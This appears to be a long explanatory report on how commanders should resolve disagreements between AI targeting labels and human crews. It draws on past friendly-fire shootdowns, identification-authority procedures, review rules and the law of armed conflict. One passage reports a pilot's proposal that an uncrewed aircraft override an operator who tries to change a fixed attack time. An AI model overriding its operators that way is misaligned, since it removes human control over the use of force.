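The US Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Fighters from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* were returning from attacks on Houthi targets in Yemen when the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook one for an incoming missile, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The cruiser launched two missiles. It destroyed one F/A-18F and narrowly missed a second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), but nobody was seriously injured.

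The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation blamed a rapid series of missteps, and behind them a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's own summary, which SeaWaves reproduces, also cites a lack of opportunities for integrated training. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some of them systemic. The shootdown is a poor test of whether people or machines identify aircraft better, because both the crew's preparation and their equipment were faulty.

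It does show how late a correction can come. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire situation, but by the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to use it. Either pilot could identify his own aircraft with certainty, but a pilot who sees a missile rising towards him has only its flight time to convince the ship's crew. The carrier was a better source because its crew had sent the jets out and were expecting them back, so friendly aircraft were likely in that part of the sky even before anyone looked at a radar screen.

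### What the three shootdowns have in common

| | Who or what was right | Further evidence | Why it didn't prevent the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Aegis's measurements, the officer who suggested a commercial flight, and the captain of *Sides* | Altitude on the ship's consoles; radar on *Sides* | Advisers relied on spoken reports, and *Sides* didn't send its assessment |
| Patriot, 2003 | The Tornado's crew, whose IFF signal never reached the battery | Headquarters' air picture; a change in the aircraft's path | Communications equipment was missing, and the battery fired before the path changed |
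| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The fighter crews | The jets' expected return; a friendly-fire warning | Commanders saw the danger too late |

Each of these crews could have learned that they might be wrong without a new sensor, because a person or system nearby already had the evidence. The difficulty was getting it to the person about to fire. But a commander can't use these cases, or the 2002 mid-air collision, to judge how often waiting is wise, because crews who fire at once and destroy a real missile rarely become the subject of a long public report.

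### Testing the first explanation

Bayes' rule gives the same probability whichever report arrives first, but people's judgements may depend on the order. On *Vincennes*, the F-14 label came almost four minutes before the shot, and the medical team thought it shaped how some of the crew understood everything afterwards. If those crew members had first seen the aircraft climb steadily for several minutes, they might have doubted the single Mode II reply instead.

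Researchers can test for such an effect by giving two groups of officers the same evidence in opposite orders. If the groups identify the target differently, the order must have influenced them. The *Vincennes* investigation can't provide that comparison, since there was only one crew and one sequence of reports.

The shootdown led the US Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. One training method from the programme teaches officers to treat an identification as a story they have to test. They look for facts that don't fit, try to explain each one, and ask whether they still believe the story.

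An officer on *Vincennes* who believed the aircraft was an F-14 would have had to explain why it was climbing, why its radar was silent and why Aegis had recorded only a Mode III code. Each fact had a possible explanation, since an attacker might stay high until the last moment, fighters can fly with their radar off, and military aircraft can also use Mode III. But the more of these explanations the officer needed, the less likely it was that all of them were true.

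The airliner story also had awkward facts to explain. A stray signal would have explained the Mode II reply, an ordinary delay the late departure, and a busy pilot the unanswered warnings. The course was three or four miles from the centre of the air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. One fact that is very hard to explain can outweigh several easy ones, so counting the awkward facts on each side isn't enough. The exercise is useful mainly because it helps the officer decide what to check next. Here that was the altitude, which somebody could have read from a console in a second or two.

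### When only seconds remain

For some threats, even that is too long. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines a US destroyer with less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit it. Its crew have set Aegis to wait for human permission, and they lose the ship. She argues that policies requiring human judgement wrongly assume there will be time for it and that people will judge better than machines.

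She is right that nobody can consult a third source in five seconds. But readers of her story know from the start that the missiles are real, whereas the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol that was wrong. A faster system with criteria as broad as the Patriot's would only have made the same mistake sooner. If a system has to fire within seconds, people must make the judgment beforehand, when they set its criteria and decide where to switch it on.

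A crew with a minute available can check one or two facts if they have agreed in advance which facts matter and who will read them. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, when the captain is close to firing. He also suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending. These modest changes would have addressed the error that Crist thought might have been pivotal.

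Asking another ship takes longer, and as at Kunduz, the question should be open. *Vincennes* instead announced an "Iranian F-14" over the radio before *Sides* had given its own view.

Crews can work out in advance which checks they will have time for. An aircraft closing at six nautical miles a minute takes 100 seconds to come from 20 miles to 10, the range by which Rogers believed he had to act. That is long enough to read the altitude twice and call *Sides*, but it wasn't long enough for a fighter to come and look, although the carrier *Forrestal* had launched one in the same minute that the airliner took off.

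## Apply the rules on who settles an identity conflict

If the evidence still doesn't show whether the software or the crew is right, somebody has to decide how to identify the object and whether to attack it. In US air defence, different people may make these two decisions. One has identification authority, the power to assign an identity to an unknown contact, and the other has engagement authority, the power to order an attack. Public documents explain fairly well who holds these powers, but they give much less guidance for cases where an AI system contradicts a manned unit.

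### Different identities on a shared data link

Ships, aircraft and missile batteries share their tracks over tactical data links such as Link 16, which US and NATO forces rely on heavily. One unit normally reports each track, and the others see the identity it assigned. A unit that disagrees can report the difference in a track-management message, and operators often compare their evidence by voice. Whoever holds identification authority then decides, and the corrected identity goes out over the link. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US manual on Link 16, refers readers to a separate manual for operating procedures.

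In a US joint operation, the joint force commander normally gives identification authority to the area air defence commander, who may pass it to regional or sector commanders. The air defence plan should state who holds it and what evidence each identity requires. That evidence may be direct, such as a pilot's view of the aircraft, or procedural, such as the aircraft following a route set aside for returning friendly flights. Friendly units with Link 16 terminals also broadcast their encrypted position and identity. If a broadcast comes from the exact place where software has marked a hostile aircraft, the software is almost certainly wrong.

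Link 16 divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, which the units share, so a corrected identity can reach the other displays within seconds. Getting the right person to decide on the correction may take much longer. The network keeps working if any one unit drops out, but identification authority doesn't automatically pass to someone else, so the plan should name a deputy.

A track's label may rest on radar, sonar, IFF or visual observation, since data links carry information from all of them (Northrop Grumman, *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking*, 2014). A crew who receive a "hostile" track should therefore ask what the label is based on. An error can also spread beyond the ships and aircraft on the link, because the data-link network is the main source for the tactical picture, which feeds the theatre commander's display (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014). A joint interface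 control officer manages the network, but that technical job doesn't in itself include deciding a track's identity.

What crews may do while they wait depends on the weapons control status:

- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

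A unit may therefore fire while a target's identity is still disputed if the status is "weapons free", but normally not if it is "weapons tight". The tighter status makes fratricide less likely but gives a real attacker a better chance of getting through. Under any status, US commanders keep the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

Sometimes a local commander has to settle the conflict. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* explains that an air base commander with delegated authority may defend the base independently or as part of a wider system. Small drones will cause many of these conflicts, because friendly ones often carry no IFF and can look identical to enemy ones.

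Little more of the American rules is public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) covers combat identification, but downloading it requires an account on a government system, and some appendices are on a classified network.

### Why "unknown" or "suspect" may be the right answer

The person with identification authority has more options than "hostile" and "civilian". Pietkiewicz gives a draft NATO standard's definitions of six identities. The table paraphrases them and adds an example of each for the vehicle under the trees.

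| Identity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Belongs to allied forces or a recognised friendly group | Its own headquarters confirms its position |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly or neutral, judging by its characteristics, behaviour or origin | It drove out of an allied base, but nobody has confirmed whose it is |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | It is delivering pipes to a building site |
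| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it, but it meets the criteria for no other identity | The crew and the software disagree, and both had a poor view |
| Suspect | Potentially belongs to the enemy or threatens friendly forces | The software reports a launcher, and the crew can see only the cab |
| Hostile | Belongs to the enemy or threatens friendly forces | The crew can see soldiers raising a missile tube |

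"Unknown" is therefore a valid result when neither report meets the criteria for another identity. Choosing the more persuasive report would show more certainty than anyone has, and other units would see "hostile" or "neutral" without knowing that anyone had disagreed. When the evidence points towards an enemy but falls short of "hostile", "suspect" is the better label because other units will then know to keep watching.

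The NATO calculation described earlier can recommend one of these labels, but in Stroscher and Schneider's prototype it only supported the operator's decision.

Neither label protects an object from attack. A crew under "weapons free" may fire at an unknown aircraft, so a commander who wants to protect a contested track has to order them to hold fire on it. People may also come to treat "suspect" as a weaker way of saying "hostile". Link 16 uses "suspect" where older systems used "unknown, assumed enemy", the label that the *Vincennes* crew first gave the Iranian airliner. It would help to set a time limit, after which somebody has to look for new evidence and confirm or change the label.

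### Close air support

When aircraft attack near friendly troops, several people have to agree before a weapon falls. The ground commander approves the attack, the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) clears the aircraft to make it, and the aircrew release the weapon. In US practice, the JTAC first sends the crew a standard briefing that includes the target's location, elevation and description. The crew read back the location, the elevation and any restrictions so the JTAC can catch a wrong digit.

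The JTAC and the crew then confirm that they are looking at the same thing, a step called target correlation. The JTAC might start with a large feature such as a road junction and lead the crew to the vehicle in small steps, asking them to describe what they see at each one. The JTAC must be satisfied before saying "cleared hot", which permits that attack. Anyone who sees a danger can call "abort", and the crew can decline to release a weapon if they aren't sure of the target. The attack stops while the JTAC and the crew sort out the disagreement.

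Correlation establishes that two people mean the same object, but they may both be wrong about what it is. This matters more if both have a display with AI labels, because they may agree within seconds on "the vehicle in the yellow box" when neither has checked whether it is a launcher. Some types of control also allow the JTAC to rely on a scout or a sensor instead of seeing the target. The crew should therefore describe the vehicle before anyone mentions the label.

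Under these procedures, a pilot's doubt can stop an attack even if the JTAC is certain. But if a classifier's label changes from "launcher" to "truck" as the aircraft approaches, the attack stops only if a person notices and calls "abort". A unit could require the JTAC or the crew to pause whenever the label changes, though frequent changes would interrupt many sound attacks.

### Planned strikes

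US forces plan deliberate attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead, according to Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. Analysts begin with target development, working out what a place is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind that description is accurate. Validation checks whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A lawyer advises, and the commander or a delegated officer decides. How closely a lawyer examines each target depends on the command and the time available.

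Validation is standard, but formal vetting is optional. This is a serious gap when a target's identity is disputed, because validation largely assumes the description is correct. A lawyer can correctly advise that a naval facility is a lawful target without knowing that the building has become a school, as happened at Minab. If a patrol's report contradicts the database, the staff should treat vetting as compulsory and take the target off the strike list until somebody has resolved the difference.

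Targets that appear during an operation go through the same checks in much less time. Lowrance and colleagues expect many more such targets in a large war, since enemy vehicles will often move before a planned strike. In their version of the process, a targeting officer or another leader in the fires cell (the team that coordinates artillery and air attacks) makes the final decision.

Fires cells already use software they only partly trust. One US artillery system can check whether a planned attack would break a safety restriction, such as a no-fire area. Lowrance and colleagues report that leaders usually still confirm this with airspace managers and others in the cell, probably because they doubt that the software has the latest picture. Checking labels with other people in the same way would help, but it takes a few minutes each time, so it will be hard to keep up with hundreds of targets.

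### What the policies on AI leave open

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It is less clear how far this covers software such as Maven, which proposes targets but isn't itself a weapon. *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) describes a review that AI weapons undergo before they enter service. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether people can trace why the system acted as it did and can switch it off if it goes wrong. These abilities would help someone investigate a disagreement but don't determine which report is right.

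No public rule seems to determine which source prevails when an AI system and a manned unit disagree about a target. Neither the directive nor public accounts of US Army and joint targeting doctrine appear to contain one. British policy calls for human involvement appropriate to the context, and NATO's principles call for accountable and traceable AI, but neither ranks a crew's report above or below a classifier's label. Rules of engagement and unit procedures may include such a rule, but they are often classified.

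A requirement for human judgement establishes who decides but doesn't tell that person which report to believe. A commander who strikes because either the software or the crew identified a launcher has exercised judgement. Leaving the question open avoids a fixed ranking, which would be wrong some of the time. In the worked example, the crew's report that the target was civilian was strong evidence by day but weak at night. But an officer with no guidance may fall back on habit.

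Hurley, a US Air Force fighter pilot, wants planners to decide before a mission which authority to give the uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force is developing to fly with fighters, and which to keep for people. They might let such an aircraft supply sensor data to help identify a contact, but allow only people to declare the contact hostile and give clearance to fire. If the aircraft lost track of a target, its operator might have to confirm that it had found the same one again before the attack continued.

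Hurley would sometimes let the machine prevail. He thinks the aircraft must be able to override an operator who tries to change an attack time that planners have fixed, and that it must break off if losses pass the level they have accepted. His proposal on identity, though, only prevents software from declaring a truck hostile. A person could still do so while the software was correctly reporting a truck.

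### Rules for breaking a tie

The table applies each proposed rule to the daytime example to show which error the rule makes more likely. It uses the same 3,000 launchers, 7,000 trucks and error rates, and again assumes that the errors are independent.

| Strike when | Trucks struck | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either source reports "hostile" | 2,240 | 45 |
| The crew report "hostile" | 1,400 | 300 |
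| The software reports "hostile" | 1,050 | 450 |
| Both report "hostile" | 210 | 705 |

Requiring agreement prevents most of the wrongful strikes but misses the most launchers. It also lets the enemy protect a launcher by deceiving only one of the two sources. As shown earlier, agreement is weaker evidence if the sources tend to make the same mistakes. The rule would also need an exception for self-defence, because a crew under missile attack can't be expected to wait until the software detects the attack.

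A human veto allows a strike on the software's report unless a person objects. If the crew examine every vehicle and object whenever they think it's a truck, the veto rule gives the same results as the agreement rule. The two rules differ when the crew can't see every vehicle. If they can see only half of the vehicles, the veto rule would strike 630 trucks and miss about 580 launchers, while the agreement rule would strike 105 trucks and miss about 1,850 launchers. Because the veto rule allows a strike when nobody objects, it gives little protection where nobody is watching. It protects even less if the person with the veto sees only the software's output and so has nothing to base an objection on.

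The source with the better overall record isn't always the one to trust in a conflict. The software classifies 85% of these vehicles correctly and the crew 83%. Yet by day, whichever source reports "truck" is right in about three conflicts out of four. If the commander always followed the software then, most of the strikes ordered against the crew's advice would hit trucks. At night, the software is more likely to be right whichever source reports "truck", but its "hostile" label still isn't reliable enough to justify a strike when the crew disagree. A useful record would therefore cover past conflicts in similar conditions and separate "hostile" reports from "not hostile" ones.

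### Adjusting human review to the conditions

Lowrance and colleagues propose a rule for how closely people should check the software's work. A controller chooses one of three levels of review based on the software's confidence in its label and the commander's tolerance of risk, which the commander sets with a dial. At the maximum level, a person verifies every stage. At the minimum level, the software runs every stage except the final authorisation, which a person always gives. At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the software's confidence or its estimate of the danger to others fails a strict test.

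The controller uses fuzzy logic, which avoids sudden jumps by letting a value belong partly to two categories. In one example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations of categories, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The designers give each combination a value from 0 for minimum review to 1 for maximum. If the four values were 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, their weighted average would be 0.5, which would mean moderate review. An average below 0.25 would mean minimum review, and one above 0.75 would mean maximum review.

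This would save analysts' time for doubtful labels, but the controller relies on the software's own confidence scores. A wrong label can still have a high score, and it would then get the least review if the commander is willing to accept risk. Turning the dial up makes wrongful strikes more likely, while turning it down lengthens the queue for review, so more launchers will have left before anyone approves a strike. The design is also untested, because Lowrance and colleagues left experiments for later work.

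The two inputs don't include a contradictory report from a patrol, but designers can add more inputs. The obvious addition is a rule that any conflict with a manned unit triggers maximum review, whatever the software's score. The rule would matter even more because Lowrance and colleagues want busy fires cells to be able to pass targets to others for quicker approval, and the officer who receives a target may not know about the unit's objection unless it is included in the file.

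None of this catches launchers that the software fails to mark, because the controller only considers detections. To find missed launchers, they suggest that analysts check samples of the imagery without cues from the software.

### Red teams and civilian-harm staff

A red team is a group that argues against a plan or an assessment. Its members can ask what the vehicle would look like if the favoured identification were wrong, and whether anyone has looked for those signs. Civilian-harm staff can add local knowledge, such as where schools and clinics are and how people usually use a road. Either group can consider a crew's doubts when the officers running the strike are too busy or too committed to do so.

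A red team's usefulness depends on what evidence it sees and whether it can stop a strike. A team that receives only the finished target file will probably find a consistent story, because somebody has already chosen between the reports. It needs the crew's own words and the image behind the software's label. A commander in a hurry can ignore a team that can only advise. Letting the team put targets on hold will prevent more wrongful strikes but also let some launchers escape. A staff with 1,000 targets a day can't have a red team examine them all, so the team should start with those on which the sources disagree.

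The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for more use of red teams to guard against mistaken identification. In 2025, under a new administration, the Pentagon began cutting the staff carrying it out, and by the time of the Minab strike Central Command's civilian-harm team was almost gone. The number of red teams still reviewing targets in 2026 isn't publicly known. Commanders can't assume that a specialist will catch a contradiction later, so a crew who disagree with a label need a direct way to reach the person with engagement authority.

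## Decide lawfully when doubt remains

Whoever has the authority to order a strike must also obey the law of armed conflict, which, as Shereshevsky explains, permits forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to. A commander who lets the vehicle under the trees drive away may have failed the troops or disobeyed an order, but hasn't broken the rules on targeting, even if the vehicle was a launcher. Striking it may break those rules if it turns out to be a pipe truck, depending on what information was available and what the commander did to check it.

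### What Additional Protocol I requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main written rules. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective. This duty isn't limited to planners, so it can also apply to a pilot about to release a bomb.

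Queguiner, in an article for the International Review of the Red Cross, stresses that all these precautions are limited to what is feasible. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. Algeria's declaration on joining, which WIPO reproduces, adds that feasibility depends on the information and means available at the time.

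Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy isn't.

Whether the presumption in Article 52 covers the vehicle depends on what is in doubt. If everyone agrees that it is an ordinary commercial truck and the doubt is whether it carries missiles, the presumption seems to apply. But if the doubt is whether it is a truck or a launcher, nobody knows whether it is the kind of object that Article 52 covers. A cautious commander would apply the presumption anyway, partly because Article 50 protects the driver. The duty to verify applies in either case.

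### The United States, the United Kingdom and states outside the treaty

The Protocol had 174 parties in 2023, according to Bill Boothby in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), and Andorra has joined since, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties, but they must still follow customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally practise them and accept them as law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran/US* (2026) treats the duties to verify a target and to cancel an attack as customary law in the war with Iran. The United States accepts that the principle of precaution applies in all armed conflicts, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026).

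The rules on doubt are more contested. Until 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective to overcome the presumption, and speculation isn't enough. But a commander who acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions may attack despite "some doubt".

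The American presumption is broader than the treaty's in two ways. In Articles of War, Boothby agrees with Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts that the Protocol's rules apply only once there is doubt, whereas the manual seems to tell soldiers to start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. The manual's presumption also covers every kind of object, so it applies whether or not the vehicle is "normally" civilian. The broader presumption may not protect the driver any better in practice. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, finds that a commander would seem to need the same evidence to justify an attack under the new wording as under the old, although starting from a presumption may make people more careful.

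Critics thought the change went too far. Dunlap (2023) argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that it could endanger both groups. The manual had warned in 2015 that a presumption might encourage defenders to stop keeping military objects apart from civilian ones. Such a presumption helps both an enemy who disguises launchers as pipe trucks and the drivers of real pipe trucks.

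The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I but reads Article 50 narrowly. In its statement on ratification, published in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, it limits the rule on doubt to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It also says the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The statement concerns people, so it applies more directly to the driver than to the vehicle.

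### How much doubt bars an attack

Voss reports that no authority or scholar now claims that the slightest doubt bars an attack. The dispute is over how much doubt is enough to bar one.

The strictest view still held is that any reasonable doubt bars an attack. This is closest to the wording of Articles 50 and 52, which use the phrase "in case of doubt" without qualification. A doubt is reasonable if there is a specific reason for it, such as a crew's report that they can see pipes. But targeting almost always involves some doubt, as a US military lawyer points out in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*. The lawyer also objects that the manual doesn't state how certain a commander has to be.

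The British view allows an attack unless the doubt is substantial. This is easier to apply in combat, but "substantial" is vague, and two honest officers could disagree about whether one crew's report creates substantial doubt.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that the certainty required for an attack should vary with the stakes. They reject a single threshold because it reflects neither how forces choose targets nor the balance the law is meant to strike. The US manual takes a broadly similar approach. The circumstances it lists as relevant include the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The danger is that a commander who exaggerates the military advantage can then attack on weaker evidence.

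The table applies the three views to the vehicle, using the probabilities that it is a launcher, which were calculated earlier from invented error rates. In all three cases, the software reports a launcher and the crew report a truck. In the third case, a low-flying drone has also reported a launcher.

| View | By day (23%) | At night (62%) | By day, after the drone's report (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
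| Any reasonable doubt bars an attack | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire, because the crew still report pipes |
| Substantial doubt bars an attack | Hold fire | Probably hold fire | Arguable |
| The stakes decide | Hold fire | Hold fire, unless a launch seems imminent and no further check is possible | Strike if many lives depend on it, otherwise keep checking |

By day, with only the two original reports, the commander doesn't need to know which view is right. The views differ most after the drone's report, when the evidence favours a launcher but a crew who can see the vehicle clearly still disagree. If the vehicle is parked and nobody is preparing to fire, more checking is the safe course under every view. If people near it are raising what looks like a missile tube, a commander who takes the strict view might hold fire, while one who weighs the stakes would strike.

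### Why a probability is not a legal standard

These percentages can inform a legal judgement, but no percentage makes an attack lawful. The US manual sets no fixed standard of proof. Voss argues that nobody can attach numbers to the factors a commander weighs, and that in practice commanders rely more on intuition and experience. In Articles of War, Boothby adds that "evidence" and "proof" are courtroom ideas, and that commanders often have to rely on information no court would admit.

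A probability also doesn't show how the commander arrived at it. Suppose the staff put the chance of a launcher at 95%, and the crew on the ridge could describe the vehicle's load within ten seconds. A commander who strikes without asking the crew has not done everything feasible to verify the target. If the commander had used every available check, a strike might be lawful even at 85%.

Whether a high probability can legally justify a strike also depends on the evidence behind it. According to the manual, being a man of military age is too speculative a basis for making someone a target, presumably even in a district where nearly all such men are fighters. Similarly, if 95 in 100 long vehicles on a road were launchers, the probability that a particular one was a launcher would exceed the commander's 90% threshold before anyone had looked at it. The commander can take the 95% into account,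 because the manual counts intelligence estimates of the enemy's presence as relevant information, but it would be a poor basis for a strike by itself.

Even if the commander is certain that the vehicle is a launcher, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the launcher is parked beside a crowded clinic, the commander may have to leave it alone or strike it later somewhere else.

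The calculation is most useful for checking what a commander claims to believe. Once the staff have put the chance that the vehicle is a launcher at 23% and explained why, it is hard to see how a commander could honestly and reasonably believe that it is one.

### Does the commander have to follow up a contrary report?

Boothby argues in Articles of War that a commander has to consider all relevant information that is reasonably available, but may then rely on whatever seems most reliable. So the commander can't ignore the crew's report of a truck, but doesn't have to accept it either. Considering the report may take only a few seconds, for instance if the crew's position shows that they are looking at a different vehicle.

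Whether the commander has to investigate further depends on what is feasible. Asking a crew already on the radio what they can see is nearly always feasible, but sending a drone may not be if the vehicle seems about to fire. The US manual's examples of feasible precautions include gathering more information, checking no-strike lists and reviewing an approved target when new information arrives. A crew's report that the target is a truck is new information.

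It is less clear whether the report obliges the commander to stop an attack already under way. Article 57 requires this once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective, and one disputed report may not make that apparent. In *Clarity and Consequence* (Articles of War, 2025), Davit Khachatryan reads the duty more broadly, as arising when there is doubt. This reading would protect more civilians, and an attacker can usually resume a suspended attack. But it would also let a single mistaken report interrupt an attack that soldiers under fire depend on.

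A contrary label from an AI system probably creates the same duty as a contrary report from a crew, because the law doesn't rank sources. The US manual says commanders may rely on information they have observed or obtained "from other persons or means", which seems broad enough to cover software. It would be strange if a commander could rely on the software to justify a strike but ignore it when it labelled the target a truck.

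But staff can't check every warning that software produces, and Voss points out that feasibility involves prioritizing competing demands on time and resources. A label from an untested model may also be little better than speculation.

The duty to follow up on a report probably depends on how reliable its source, whether a crew or a classifier, has been in similar conditions. A headquarters therefore has a legal reason to measure error rates. It can defend a decision not to follow up on every "truck" label the software produces in snow if it has shown that those labels are nearly worthless, but not if it has never tested them.

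### Whether better sensors raise the standard

Khachatryan argues that better technology makes the law more demanding. His example is uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead of a fighter, extend its view and draw enemy fire, giving the pilot more time to think. Because more information is then reasonably available, a mistake that was once excusable may become a failure of diligence. *The Iranian School Strike* applies similar reasoning to Minab, where a visual inspection would have revealed the fence and the playground.

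Feasibility has always depended on the means available, and the alternative would be to excuse a commander who had a drone ready and didn't look. One objection is that this penalises forces for buying good equipment. An army without drones might lawfully strike the vehicle on evidence that would be inadequate for an army with a drone overhead, although the driver would be killed in either case. A force might even avoid collecting information that could later count against it.

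A state's legal duty is harder to determine when it gives up means it once had. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the US defence secretary cut the programme against that advice and that the Pentagon may now restore part of it. If feasibility depends only on the staff who remain, a government could reduce its legal obligations by dismissing the people who check targets. Voss's account of feasibility partly answers this problem, because a reviewer can ask whether the military gave humanitarian concerns appropriate priority.

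Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into the Minab strike at unprecedented speed while reducing the opportunities to verify it. But according to the US manual, the law doesn't prevent decisions "at the speed of relevance". Both can be right, depending on the target. A commander has little choice but to decide quickly about a launcher that may fire within minutes, but a building that has been on a list for years doesn't become urgent because software can process the list in an afternoon. Time pressure is a weaker excuse for limited verification when the attacker created it.

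Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether anyone can separate human error at Minab from the technology, since targeting software shapes how people process intelligence. This matters legally because training people to resist a known bias may be a feasible precaution. The US manual classes such measures as going beyond what the law requires, but Boothby argues in his Articles of War commentary that if a military knows a bias causes misidentification and knows how to reduce it, reducing it is part of the duty to verify. On his view, a headquarters would be at legal risk if its own exercises showed that tired officers approve wrong labels and it changed nothing.

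### When the vehicle is either hostile or friendly

If the software labels the vehicle hostile and the crew reports that it is friendly, the presumption of civilian status doesn't settle the disagreement, because neither source identifies the vehicle as civilian. The precautions in Article 57 protect civilians, not the attacker's own soldiers. The rules of engagement and the right of self-defence govern the decision instead. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) notes that the rules of engagement must comply with the laws of war.

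Self-defence depends on what the vehicle is doing as well as whose it is. If it is firing at the commander's troops, they may fire back even while its identity is in dispute. If it is driving towards them, the commander has to judge whether that shows hostile intent, and the crew's report is a strong reason to think it doesn't. A commander who dismisses the report and kills friendly soldiers could face discipline under national military law for neglect of duty, even without violating the law of armed conflict.

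When reports conflict over whether a vehicle is friendly or hostile, the commander should first ask whether it could be civilian. A system that offers only the labels "friend" and "hostile" can hide that possibility. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were defending their ship against a fighter, but they also had a duty to verify the target because the aircraft might have been an airliner. Bystanders also keep their legal protection, whoever owns the vehicle.

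### How reviewers judge the commander afterwards

Reviewers are supposed to ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Austria's declaration on Article 57, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, refers to the information actually available to the commander. Nasu (2025) warns that reviewers apply the law differently from commanders, who rely on training and supervision to build it into operations. Reviewers use it to evaluate what has already happened. A reviewer who knows that the vehicle was a truck may find the crew's report more convincing than it could have seemed at the time.

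The US manual calls for both an honest belief and professional judgement, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Voss takes this to mean that a belief must be reasonable as well as sincere, but notes that the legal scholar Geoff Corn has shown other readings are possible, including a purely subjective one. If sincerity were enough, automation bias would become a defence, because a commander who blindly trusts software sincerely believes what it reports.

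Suppose two commanders each strike the vehicle, which turns out to be a pipe truck. One had asked the crew for details, learned that they could see only the cab, knew that the software rarely mislabelled trucks in such conditions and believed a launch was imminent. The other heard the crew say "truck" and fired without asking anything. The first may well have acted lawfully, but the second probably didn't. The same reasoning applies if the crew call the vehicle a launcher and the commander ignores a well-tested classifier that labels it a truck. Khachatryan expects reviewers to ask whether the operator understood the system's confidence levels and warnings.

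A commander may never have received the contrary report, as seems to have happened at Minab. It would be unfair to blame the commander for not considering a remark in a database they couldn't see. The state may still have breached its duty to verify, because its forces had the information and failed to pass it on. An enemy's misconduct doesn't remove that duty either. Boothby (2026) suggests in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that Iran may have broken its own obligation to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, but the attacker would still have had to check what the building was.

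A breach of these duties isn't automatically a crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime and that intent and knowledge are notoriously hard to prove. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that a reckless attack may still be criminal. According to an analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), US military law is a more realistic route to prosecution. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school.

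According to *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020), US commanders need only credible information that merits further review to report an incident. They don't have to establish first that anyone broke the law. If a crew had warned that the vehicle was a truck and a strike then killed its driver, the crew's warning would qualify.

### Which records of the disagreement matter

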